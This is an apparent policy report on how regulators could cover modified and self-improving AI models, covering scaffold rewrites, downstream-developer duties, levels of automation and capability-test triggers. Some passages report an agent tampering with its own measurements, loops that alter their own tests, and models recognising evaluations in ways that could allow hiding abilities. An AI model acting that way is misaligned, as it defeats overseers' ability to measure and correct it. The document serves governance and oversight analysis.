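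CERRE lists agent scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risks, along with new tools, data sources and system prompts. The substantial-modification test can therefore cover a rewritten scaffold, which no compute threshold does, but it applies only to high-risk systems. General programming isn't on the list of high-risk purposes, so a coding agent could rewrite itself repeatedly without any of the changes legally counting as a substantial modification.

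A company can also make a system high-risk by giving it a new purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the chatbot itself.

### A scaffold that rewrites itself every night

Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider foresaw in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Without this exemption, a company selling an agent that ranks job applicants and rewrites part of its scaffold every night could need 365 assessments a year. A separate provision for systems that continue to learn after release exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. It is debatable whether rewriting code counts as learning, but the general definition of substantial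 modification leads to the same result.

The company could therefore specify in the first assessment what the agent may change. It might let the agent edit how it reads CVs, but not add tools, use new kinds of data or alter the ranking criteria. It might also require accuracy to stay within a stated range for each group of applicants. Nightly edits within these limits would need no new assessment, but an edit that let the agent search applicants' social media would need one.

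Such limits are difficult to set for code that doesn't exist yet. A company that wants flexibility will describe the permitted changes broadly, and an assessor who accepts a broad description approves edits that nobody has seen. Limits on the agent's measured behaviour are probably safer than limits on types of edit, provided the agent can't tamper with the measurements, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

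Small changes can also add up. If each nightly rewrite increased the share of good applicants the agent wrongly rejects by 0.05 percentage points, no single rewrite would look substantial, but the share would be 18 points higher after a year. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. A quarterly review would catch the increase at about 4.6 points.

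CERRE otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, and warns that even periodic reviews would add to companies' burden. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the members that gave the series support or input, would benefit from fewer assessments. The advice is still reasonable, because no company could carry out a full assessment every night.

A planned change to one system can cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one program rates patients' surgical risk, and programs from other companies use the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm levels. An update that makes the rating more accurate could still push the other programs outside the range in which their makers tested them. The risks of the combination would then have changed even though no individual system had undergone a substantial modification. The same could happen in a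 team of agents when one rewrites itself.

General-purpose agents don't fit the test well, because nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose and there is no baseline for comparison. An office agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates as part of a larger task, even though nobody decided to use it for hiring. CERRE finds the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour, and asks the AI Office for guidance on who would be responsible.

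The American state laws on frontier models contain no comparable test for systems. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act cover models based on training compute, so adding a scaffold cannot bring a model within their scope. A frontier developer that puts a covered model into a self-rewriting agent keeps its existing duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but an outsider who builds the same agent has none. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model combined with other software as a derivative, but would not have put duties on the outsider either.

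### The modifier or the original developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another developer's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. Someone who runs a self-rewriting agent on another company's model is a downstream developer under this definition. The company that made the model is the upstream developer.

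The main argument for regulating downstream developers is that an upstream developer can't predict every modification. A downstream developer can undo the original safeguards or add a dangerous ability, and a regulator can intervene directly only if that developer has legal duties. These duties could range from registering with an authority to testing the modified model and adding new safeguards. Even if registration were the only duty, regulators would learn more about who modifies models and how. That information would be useful, since Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from downstream modifications "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused harm.

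The main argument against regulating downstream developers is that there are so many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Many downstream developers are small, know little about how the original developer trained the model, and may be unable to test it properly. Some would leave the market to avoid the cost of complying, and others might ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to enforce them.

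A law could exempt small companies or modifications that use little compute, but a compute minimum would exempt every scaffold change. Williams and colleagues also consider a general criterion, under which developers have duties if they have reason to believe their modification probably raises risk to an unacceptable level. This would cover scaffolds, but developers would have to judge their own work. Somebody who improves a coding agent may not realise it has also become better at hacking.

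Upstream developers are fewer and richer than the developers who modify their models, and they know their own models. A regulator could require them to test likely modifications, leave a safety margin for later improvements, vet customers, and stop those who make prohibited changes. One suggested restriction would block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute unless the upstream developer carries out extra checks. But upstream developers might prohibit too much, and the regulator would depend on them to act against a dangerous modification.

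Williams and colleagues conclude that upstream regulation will be necessary. They would add voluntary guidance for everyone, and targeted downstream duties if modifiers can still raise risk unacceptably. The case for upstream regulation is convincing for models that customers use over the internet, because the provider could in principle notice a self-improvement loop and suspend the account. The provider doesn't host the customer's scaffold, but an agent that rewrites its own code sends parts of that code to the model.

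### When anyone can download the model

Publishing the weights removes most of the upstream developer's control.

| Duty of the upstream developer | Model used over the internet | Model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Test likely modifications | Can act on new results at any time | Can act only before publication |
| Leave a safety margin | Can adjust it later | Must set it before publication |
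| Vet customers | Works at sign-up | Fails once copies circulate |
| Monitor or block modifications | Works through the provider's service | Impossible on private servers |
| Prohibit modifications in the licence | Can close the account | Must find the violator and sue |
| Share information about risks | Possible | Possible |

Most of the useful work must therefore happen before a developer publishes its model. The developer could run a scaffold-rewriting loop on the model and use the result to decide whether to publish it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, a small sum for a company that has spent millions on training. A law could reasonably require such a trial for models that are already close to having a dangerous ability.

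The trial would show only what current methods can do. *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that a system called ELITE raised a score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. The start-up Weco says that its AIDE² agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026). If these results hold up on other tasks, a developer's own engineers could badly underestimate how much a later scaffold will improve performance.

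The upstream developer may never learn about the improvement. CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require someone who modifies a system to notify the original provider. If a modification makes a system high-risk, the original provider must normally help the new provider comply, but it can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting such changes in advance.

Downstream duties are more practical for open-weight models in one respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier who has the weights may be better able to find and reduce risks than one who can only send requests over the internet. But a regulator would have more trouble finding that modifier, because there is no customer account to trace.

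### Defining an improvement loop

A law could also regulate the self-improvement loop itself, regardless of who runs it or which model it uses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". The institute is working with developers and researchers on guidance. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

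The strictest definitions of AI self-improvement cover almost no existing systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that the term often means AI research with no human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says the company hasn't reached that point. A rule using either definition would exempt the Darwin Gödel Machine because people chose its tests and wrote its search rules.

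A definition that included any use of AI to improve AI would cover far too much. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Under such a definition, nearly all of Anthropic's software work on its models could count as self-improvement, and so could an online shop's recommendation software that retrains daily on customers' clicks.

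虎嗅网's overview proposes two narrower conditions. The change must last beyond the current task, and the improved system must help make the next improvement. An agent that keeps a better editing tool and uses it in later rounds meets both conditions, but a model that only reasons for longer does not.

The result also depends on which parts count as the system. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. If it is only the model, the Darwin Gödel Machine never improves itself, but if it includes the scaffold, every successful rewrite of the scaffold is self-improvement. If it also includes the company's staff and computers, ordinary research is self-improvement too. A law would need to name the parts it covers, such as the weights, the scaffold and the training data.

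Control of the tests should be a separate criterion because, as Chen and colleagues note, an improvement loop uses tests in place of a person's judgment. A system that can change its tests can make itself look better without improving, and people may not notice if it also approves its own changes.

The table lists four possible criteria based on these arguments. The operator holds the evidence for each one, and an outside auditor would need access to it.

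| Criterion | What an auditor would look for | Ordinary work it could also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Changes carry over to later rounds | Saved versions of the weights or scaffold | An assistant that keeps notes on a user's preferences |
| The improved version makes the next change | Logs showing which version wrote each edit | Programmers using a coding tool to improve that tool |
| The system can change its own tests | File permissions and the history of the test code | An agent that writes tests for a new feature |
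| Nobody approves changes before use | Approval records | Automatic software updates |

Any one criterion would cover a lot of harmless engineering, and combining them doesn't fully solve the problem. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 advises ordinary software teams to set up a small loop in which an agent improves its own scaffold. It also advises them to save every version, score each one on the same tests, keep some of those tests hidden, and be able to undo changes. Such a loop meets the first two criteria, and its precautions are much the same as those a regulator would want. Requiring a licence would discourage this fairly careful form of automation, but a record-keeping rule would add little work.

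### Five levels of automation

虎嗅网's commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", July 2026) proposes regulating loops by how much of the work AI does without people. It argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals focus on abilities and catastrophic risks, with too little on the parts of the loop. The table's last column adds ordinary work that each level might cover.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule | Ordinary work it might cover |
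|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists human researchers | No extra restrictions | Autocompleting code |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated environment and logs | Tuning a program's settings overnight |
| 3 | Proposes ideas and changes a system's structure | Limited access to resources and compulsory outside tests | Letting an agent rewrite its own tools |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audits | Running a small AI company mostly with agents |
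| 5 | Completes the whole loop with little human help | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of every experiment | Little or none today |

Level 1 imposes no duties, so it needs no inspector. At level 2, an auditor could check the logs and whether the loop has an internet connection. At level 3, an independent laboratory would test the changed system if someone submitted it. Levels 4 and 5 would need inspectors inside the company to examine how staff choose experiments, judge results and approve changes.

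Counting AI-written code would be easier than sending in inspectors, but the count can mislead. 虎嗅网's overview reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, while only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction. By the first figure, a company would seem to be near level 4, but the second suggests that people still supervise most of the work. Neither figure measures how carefully those people read the code. If a law counted approvals, a company could comply by having an employee approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them.

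A system may also fit different levels for different parts of its work. Salvaggio describes a study from summer 2026 in which agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents could build the software for experiments, but did badly at choosing what to test and recognising when an approach had failed. Rewriting a scaffold depends more on building software than on those judgements, so a scaffold-rewriting loop could run largely without people well before AI can manage a whole research programme.

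Other writers use different scales. 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (September 2026) reserves its top level for systems that can modify their own improvement mechanism. Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, arguably belongs there because it can edit its procedure for proposing improvements. The July commentary describes it as well short of full recursive self-improvement, because people supply its tests and computing resources and its underlying model doesn't change. If a legislature applied the July commentary's penalties to systems that meet the September article's top-level definition, it could prohibit unsupervised work on a program that would probably be at level 3 on the July scale.

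The July commentary's proposed controls are more useful than its level numbers. One control would prevent a single system from proposing, making, testing and approving the same change. Another would require a person to approve every major change before use. The commentary also recommends tamper-proof logs, access for outside evaluators, and liability insurance that increases with the level. A large laboratory could assign the steps to different teams, but in a small group one person may control every step even if they are formally separate.

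### A private group with a downloaded model

Suppose three programmers in the EU own a server with eight H100 chips. They download the 70B example and spend a week running an agent that rewrites its scaffold to get better at finding software flaws. They don't train the model, and they keep the agent to themselves.

| Rule | Duty | Who owes it | What would bring the case to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
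| EU compute thresholds | None for changing the scaffold | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | None, unless the agent has a listed purpose | The group, if it does | Registration, a complaint or an inspection |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, if the group were in California or New York | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Proposed upstream duty | Test the effect of better scaffolds | The original developer | Publication of the weights |
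| Proposed downstream duty | Register the modification and report incidents | The group | Its own registration, a tip-off or an incident |
| Level 3 of the July scale | Limit the agent's resources and submit it for outside tests | The group | Its own request for tests, a tip-off or an incident |

Existing law would require nothing from the group for running the loop. Even if the agent had a high-risk purpose, the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as development work before a system goes on the market or into use. CERRE notes that the second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the group might lose it by letting the agent examine working computer systems. The group would still have no high-risk duties unless the agent had a listed purpose. If the agent broke into someone's computer, the police could investigate under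 ordinary hacking laws, but only after the attack.

The two proposals that apply to the group directly depend on it to come forward. The authorities could get a customer name and payment record from a server rental, but not the purpose of the computation. The best time to intervene is when the group offers the agent to others. A law could require anyone who sells or publishes a self-rewriting agent to keep its version history, describe what it can change, and provide test results. Most teams that use such agents only internally would have no new duties.

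If the group never shares the agent, the most useful duty is probably to keep records. Loops like the Darwin Gödel Machine already save each working version, so this would take almost no extra work. If the group hadn't deleted the records, investigators could use them after an attack to find out which change gave the agent a dangerous ability and whether anyone had approved it.

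## Capability tests as the trigger for modified models

A capability trigger depends only on what the finished model or system can do, whereas a rule about agents or improvement loops has to describe how a system improves. If a version of the 70B example could break into well-defended computers, the trigger would apply whether its owner had fine-tuned it for $30, rewritten its scaffold or let it work longer on each problem.

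To write a rule based on capability tests, lawmakers must choose an ability, a test for it, a score that counts as passing and the duties that follow. Companies tried the idea first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original version of Anthropic's safety policy, which set capability levels and the safeguards needed at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

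A capability trigger can also back up a compute threshold. Test results come later than a compute estimate, but they can reveal a capable model that the threshold missed. The EU's AI Act combines the two this way.

### The EU's power to designate a model

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". A model has systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has these capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to them. *Article 52* lets the Commission decide this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

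The European Commission's *Recital 111* presents these individual decisions as a complement to the general threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, they also remedy cases where a provider has failed to notify the Commission or nobody had realised that a model met the conditions.

The Commission must consider the criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The first are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Later criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. No single score determines the outcome, so the Commission can respond to an unusual model, but a developer can't easily predict what it will decide.

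The Commission could therefore designate an improved version of the 70B example even though its total compute was still about 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The designated model would then need a provider to carry out the duties. Someone who makes a small modification is not normally a provider under the one-third rule, but a change large enough to justify designation would probably meet the rule's underlying test of significant change.

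The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under this power by early December 2026, though it could have made one without publishing it.

Finding a model that qualifies may be harder than designating it. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission's AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. If the AI Office learned about OpenAI's models from a blog post, it has little chance of hearing about a version of the 70B model on a private server.

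### A ban on models that "can easily be modified"

A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would apply a capability trigger to abilities that a model doesn't have yet. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to ban any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or better abilities across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

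SB 1047 would have required developers to consider what others might do to their models. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further, because the possibility of an easy modification would be enough to make a model illegal. The summary doesn't define "easily", so the agency would have to set a budget for its testers. The modifications described earlier suggest that a model's legality could depend heavily on that budget.

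| Modification | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|
| One small fine-tuning round on the 70B model | $30 |
| Training the 70B model on 10 billion tokens from a stronger model | $3,000 |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run | $22,000 |
| Training the 70B model on another trillion tokens of code | $294,000 |

Testers with a budget of $10,000 could try many fine-tunes and some distillation, but not a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agency would also have to decide how skilled the testers could be and which data they could use.

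A workable test would also have to exclude help from models that already have the banned abilities. Otherwise, if a superintelligent model existed, a developer might easily transfer some of its abilities to an ordinary model, or write a scaffold that passed every hard question to the superintelligent one. Almost any model could then count as easily modified.

A successful attempt would prove that the modification was possible, but a failed one would show only that these testers hadn't managed it within their budget. A better scaffold published a month later could make a legal model illegal without any change to its weights. If the model was open-weight, the agency couldn't destroy every copy.

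The bill's supporters could reply that a ban on superintelligence should err on the side of caution, since a mistake could be irreversible. That would justify a generous testing budget, but developers facing prison would still need to know what the budget was. The agency would also have to choose which tasks to test and which people to compare the models with, because the best models of 2026 already beat most people at many kinds of intellectual work.

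### Measuring how much a model has changed

A regulator could instead wait until someone has modified a model, then compare it with the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how to tell when a model's behaviour has changed enough for it to count as a new model under the AI Act. It proposes measures but leaves the cutoff to policymakers.

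Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. Tests estimate the level of difficulty a model can handle in each of four cognitive domains, and the distance between two models is the sum of the differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

The table gives invented levels for the 70B example after two companies fine-tune it in turn.

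| Version | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Distance from previous version | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | | |
| First fine-tune | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second fine-tune | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the cutoff were 0.8, neither company's change would reach it, but the final model would count as new when compared with the original. The distances add up because both companies pushed the levels in the same direction. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the measure partly for this property. If they had used only the largest change in any one domain, the two steps would measure 0.4 and 0.3, but the overall change would be 0.6, less than their sum. Their measure could therefore detect many small modifications by different companies, which a separate compute limit for each company misses. But it treats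 losses like gains, so a model that had forgotten a great deal could also count as new.

Models with identical profiles can still answer individual questions differently. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest giving both models the same multiple-choice questions and recording the probability each assigns to every option. For each question, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. A measure called CAPA, from earlier work by Goel and colleagues, then corrects for chance:

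CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each question has four options, and the original 70B model gives the correct one an average probability of 0.6 and the fine-tuned version 0.7. If the models were otherwise independent, the expected agreement would be:

0.6 × 0.7 + (0.4 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.46

If the observed agreement is 0.73, CAPA is 0.27/0.54, or 0.5. A value of 1 means the models always choose the same option with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if CAPA fell below some cutoff.

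The two measures can give different results. If a modified model gave the same answers as the original up to a certain difficulty but did far better on the next level, its profile would change substantially, while CAPA could remain high.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. They acknowledge that a profile would not flag a model that improved at only a few tasks. This is a serious weakness for safety, because someone who fine-tunes a model for hacking may change little else. CAPA with a set of security questions would be more sensitive, but it depends heavily on which questions the regulator picks. It also suits multiple-choice tests better than the long, open-ended tasks that agents do.

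A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. For example, fine-tuning that removes refusals may leave the capability profile almost unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also profiling the model's propensities, or how it tends to behave, but leave this to future work.

### Cheaper proxies for testing

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, such as the cost of the modification, the compute it used, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights changed. The EU's one-third rule is one such proxy.

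They argue that a regulator should first run experiments to check whether a proxy predicts changes in behaviour. Their example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Researchers would convert GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit versions, test each one, and calculate its distance from the original. If the number of bits reliably predicted the distance, the regulator could set its cutoff in bits. In their comparison of proxies, neither compute nor data applies to quantisation, so a compute rule could not measure this modification.

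Fine-tuning would be harder to study. LoRA and full fine-tuning can use different amounts of compute for a similar result, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Pacchiardi and colleagues would therefore test the most popular methods separately. They did not run these experiments, and they doubt that developers will soon be able to predict the largest change a given amount of fine-tuning could cause.

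Their definition of a modified model excludes better prompts, scaffolds and tools, as well as choosing among many attempts. These may improve performance but leave the underlying model the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, would still be running the original model however much it improved its scaffold.

### When a developer retests its models

Developers' own safety policies are less concerned with whether a model is legally new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways:

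- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

For the second condition, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. It admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

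The retesting rules have become less mechanical. From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Under the six-month limit, fine-tuning could trigger a retest even if it used almost no compute.

Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither a fine-tune nor a new scaffold automatically triggers a retest. Anthropic could therefore wait until the next regular report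 to assess a scaffold that greatly improves an old model.

These are voluntary commitments about Anthropic's own models. They would not apply to the 70B example, or to a stranger who improved it.

### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews.

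The main estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A regulator who watched only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed it.

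The public can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to work without clear answers.

The estimate is too imprecise to show whether progress has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

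On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold takes expected progress into account. By acting on expectations, Anthropic avoids waiting for benchmarks that measure finished research, but it hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision.

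Doubling the pace of overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold improvement. Twice that pace means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

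Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers need computers for experiments as well as time to think. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' effort, so tripling progress without extra computers takes nine times the effort. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. Although the model is simple, it suggests that a rule triggered by doubled progress would take effect only after AI had multiplied researchers' work several times over.

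Surveys might give an earlier warning, but METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were broad. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research the AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures could help a regulator supervise a large laboratory, but they would be much less useful for supervising three programmers with a server, who have no earlier rate of progress to compare with.

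### Why a test can miss an ability

A test measures a model in a particular scaffold with a limited amount of inference. Liu and colleagues found that the same DeepSeek model scored 45% on software-repair tasks in one scaffold and 75% in another. If the law set the cutoff at 60%, the choice of scaffold would decide whether the rule applied. A developer could choose a weak scaffold to avoid the rule, and an honest developer might use one because they didn't know of a better scaffold.

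High scores can also be misleading. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to a March 2026 item in METR's *Notes*. A capability trigger based only on the automatic score could therefore cover systems less useful than they seem.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. In another of the *Notes*, from November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model would need to recognise a capability test before it could deliberately fail it to hide an ability, though this finding does not show that any of the models did so. Anthropic's *Risk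 Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

Money and staff time limit how often anyone can test. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks on the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $350, so testing all 80 of its new agents that way would have cost $28,000, more than the whole run. Testing only the final agent would be cheaper, but Wang and colleagues found that one version's score poorly predicts what its successors can do. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and no regulator could repeat that for every modified model on Hugging Face.

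Even a cheap and accurate test would help only if someone ran it. Under the laws described earlier, a person who privately improves the 70B example with a small fine-tune or a new scaffold has no general duty to test the result. The EU could evaluate a model, but only if it had a reason to suspect it.

### Testing before release and retesting later

The most practical response is to require the original developer to test a model thoroughly before publishing its weights. The developer would fine-tune it on risky tasks, try the best available scaffolds and allow plenty of inference. Anthropic's early policy set a figure of 1% of compute for one part of this work, drawing out a model's abilities. For the 70B example, 1% of the original training compute is 6.3×10^22 FLOP, or about $44,000 at the optimistic chip price used earlier. That would pay for 1,500 small fine-tuning rounds, or for the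 model to generate 450 billion tokens while attempting test tasks. A fixed budget like this could also provide a usable definition of "easily" in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Since later methods may be better, the developer should also leave a safety margin. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. An earlier version had specified a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic dropped the number because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one.

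A sixfold margin could also disappear quickly. Some techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had compute-equivalent gains above 20, so a single new technique could use up the margin for one ability.

Regular retesting would at least show when the margin had gone. But Anthropic's interval of three to six months is long enough for an outsider to complete between six and 13 two-week runs like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A public body could test the most widely used open-weight models with the latest scaffolds every few months and publish warnings. Companies would then know which systems needed better protection, and the European Commission would have evidence for a designation, although no copies would be recalled.

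Laws could make outside testing compulsory for large developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could test unreleased models and new scaffolds as staff develop them, but they would not see what outsiders do with published weights.

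Training compute would still help decide who must test, a role close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. If developers above the compute threshold only had to run a standard set of tests at the first stage, lawmakers could set the threshold fairly low without imposing audits and safety protocols on all of them. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would include the original developer of the 70B example, whose tests could then cover likely modifications.

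Modified models need a different trigger for safety testing, because the compute used to modify a model is a poor indicator of its capabilities. Most self-improvement loops already score each new version, so a law could require a separate safety test whenever that score had risen by, say, ten percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% would have required three such tests, instead of one for each of its 80 new versions. However, a programming score is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and a private group could ignore the requirement.
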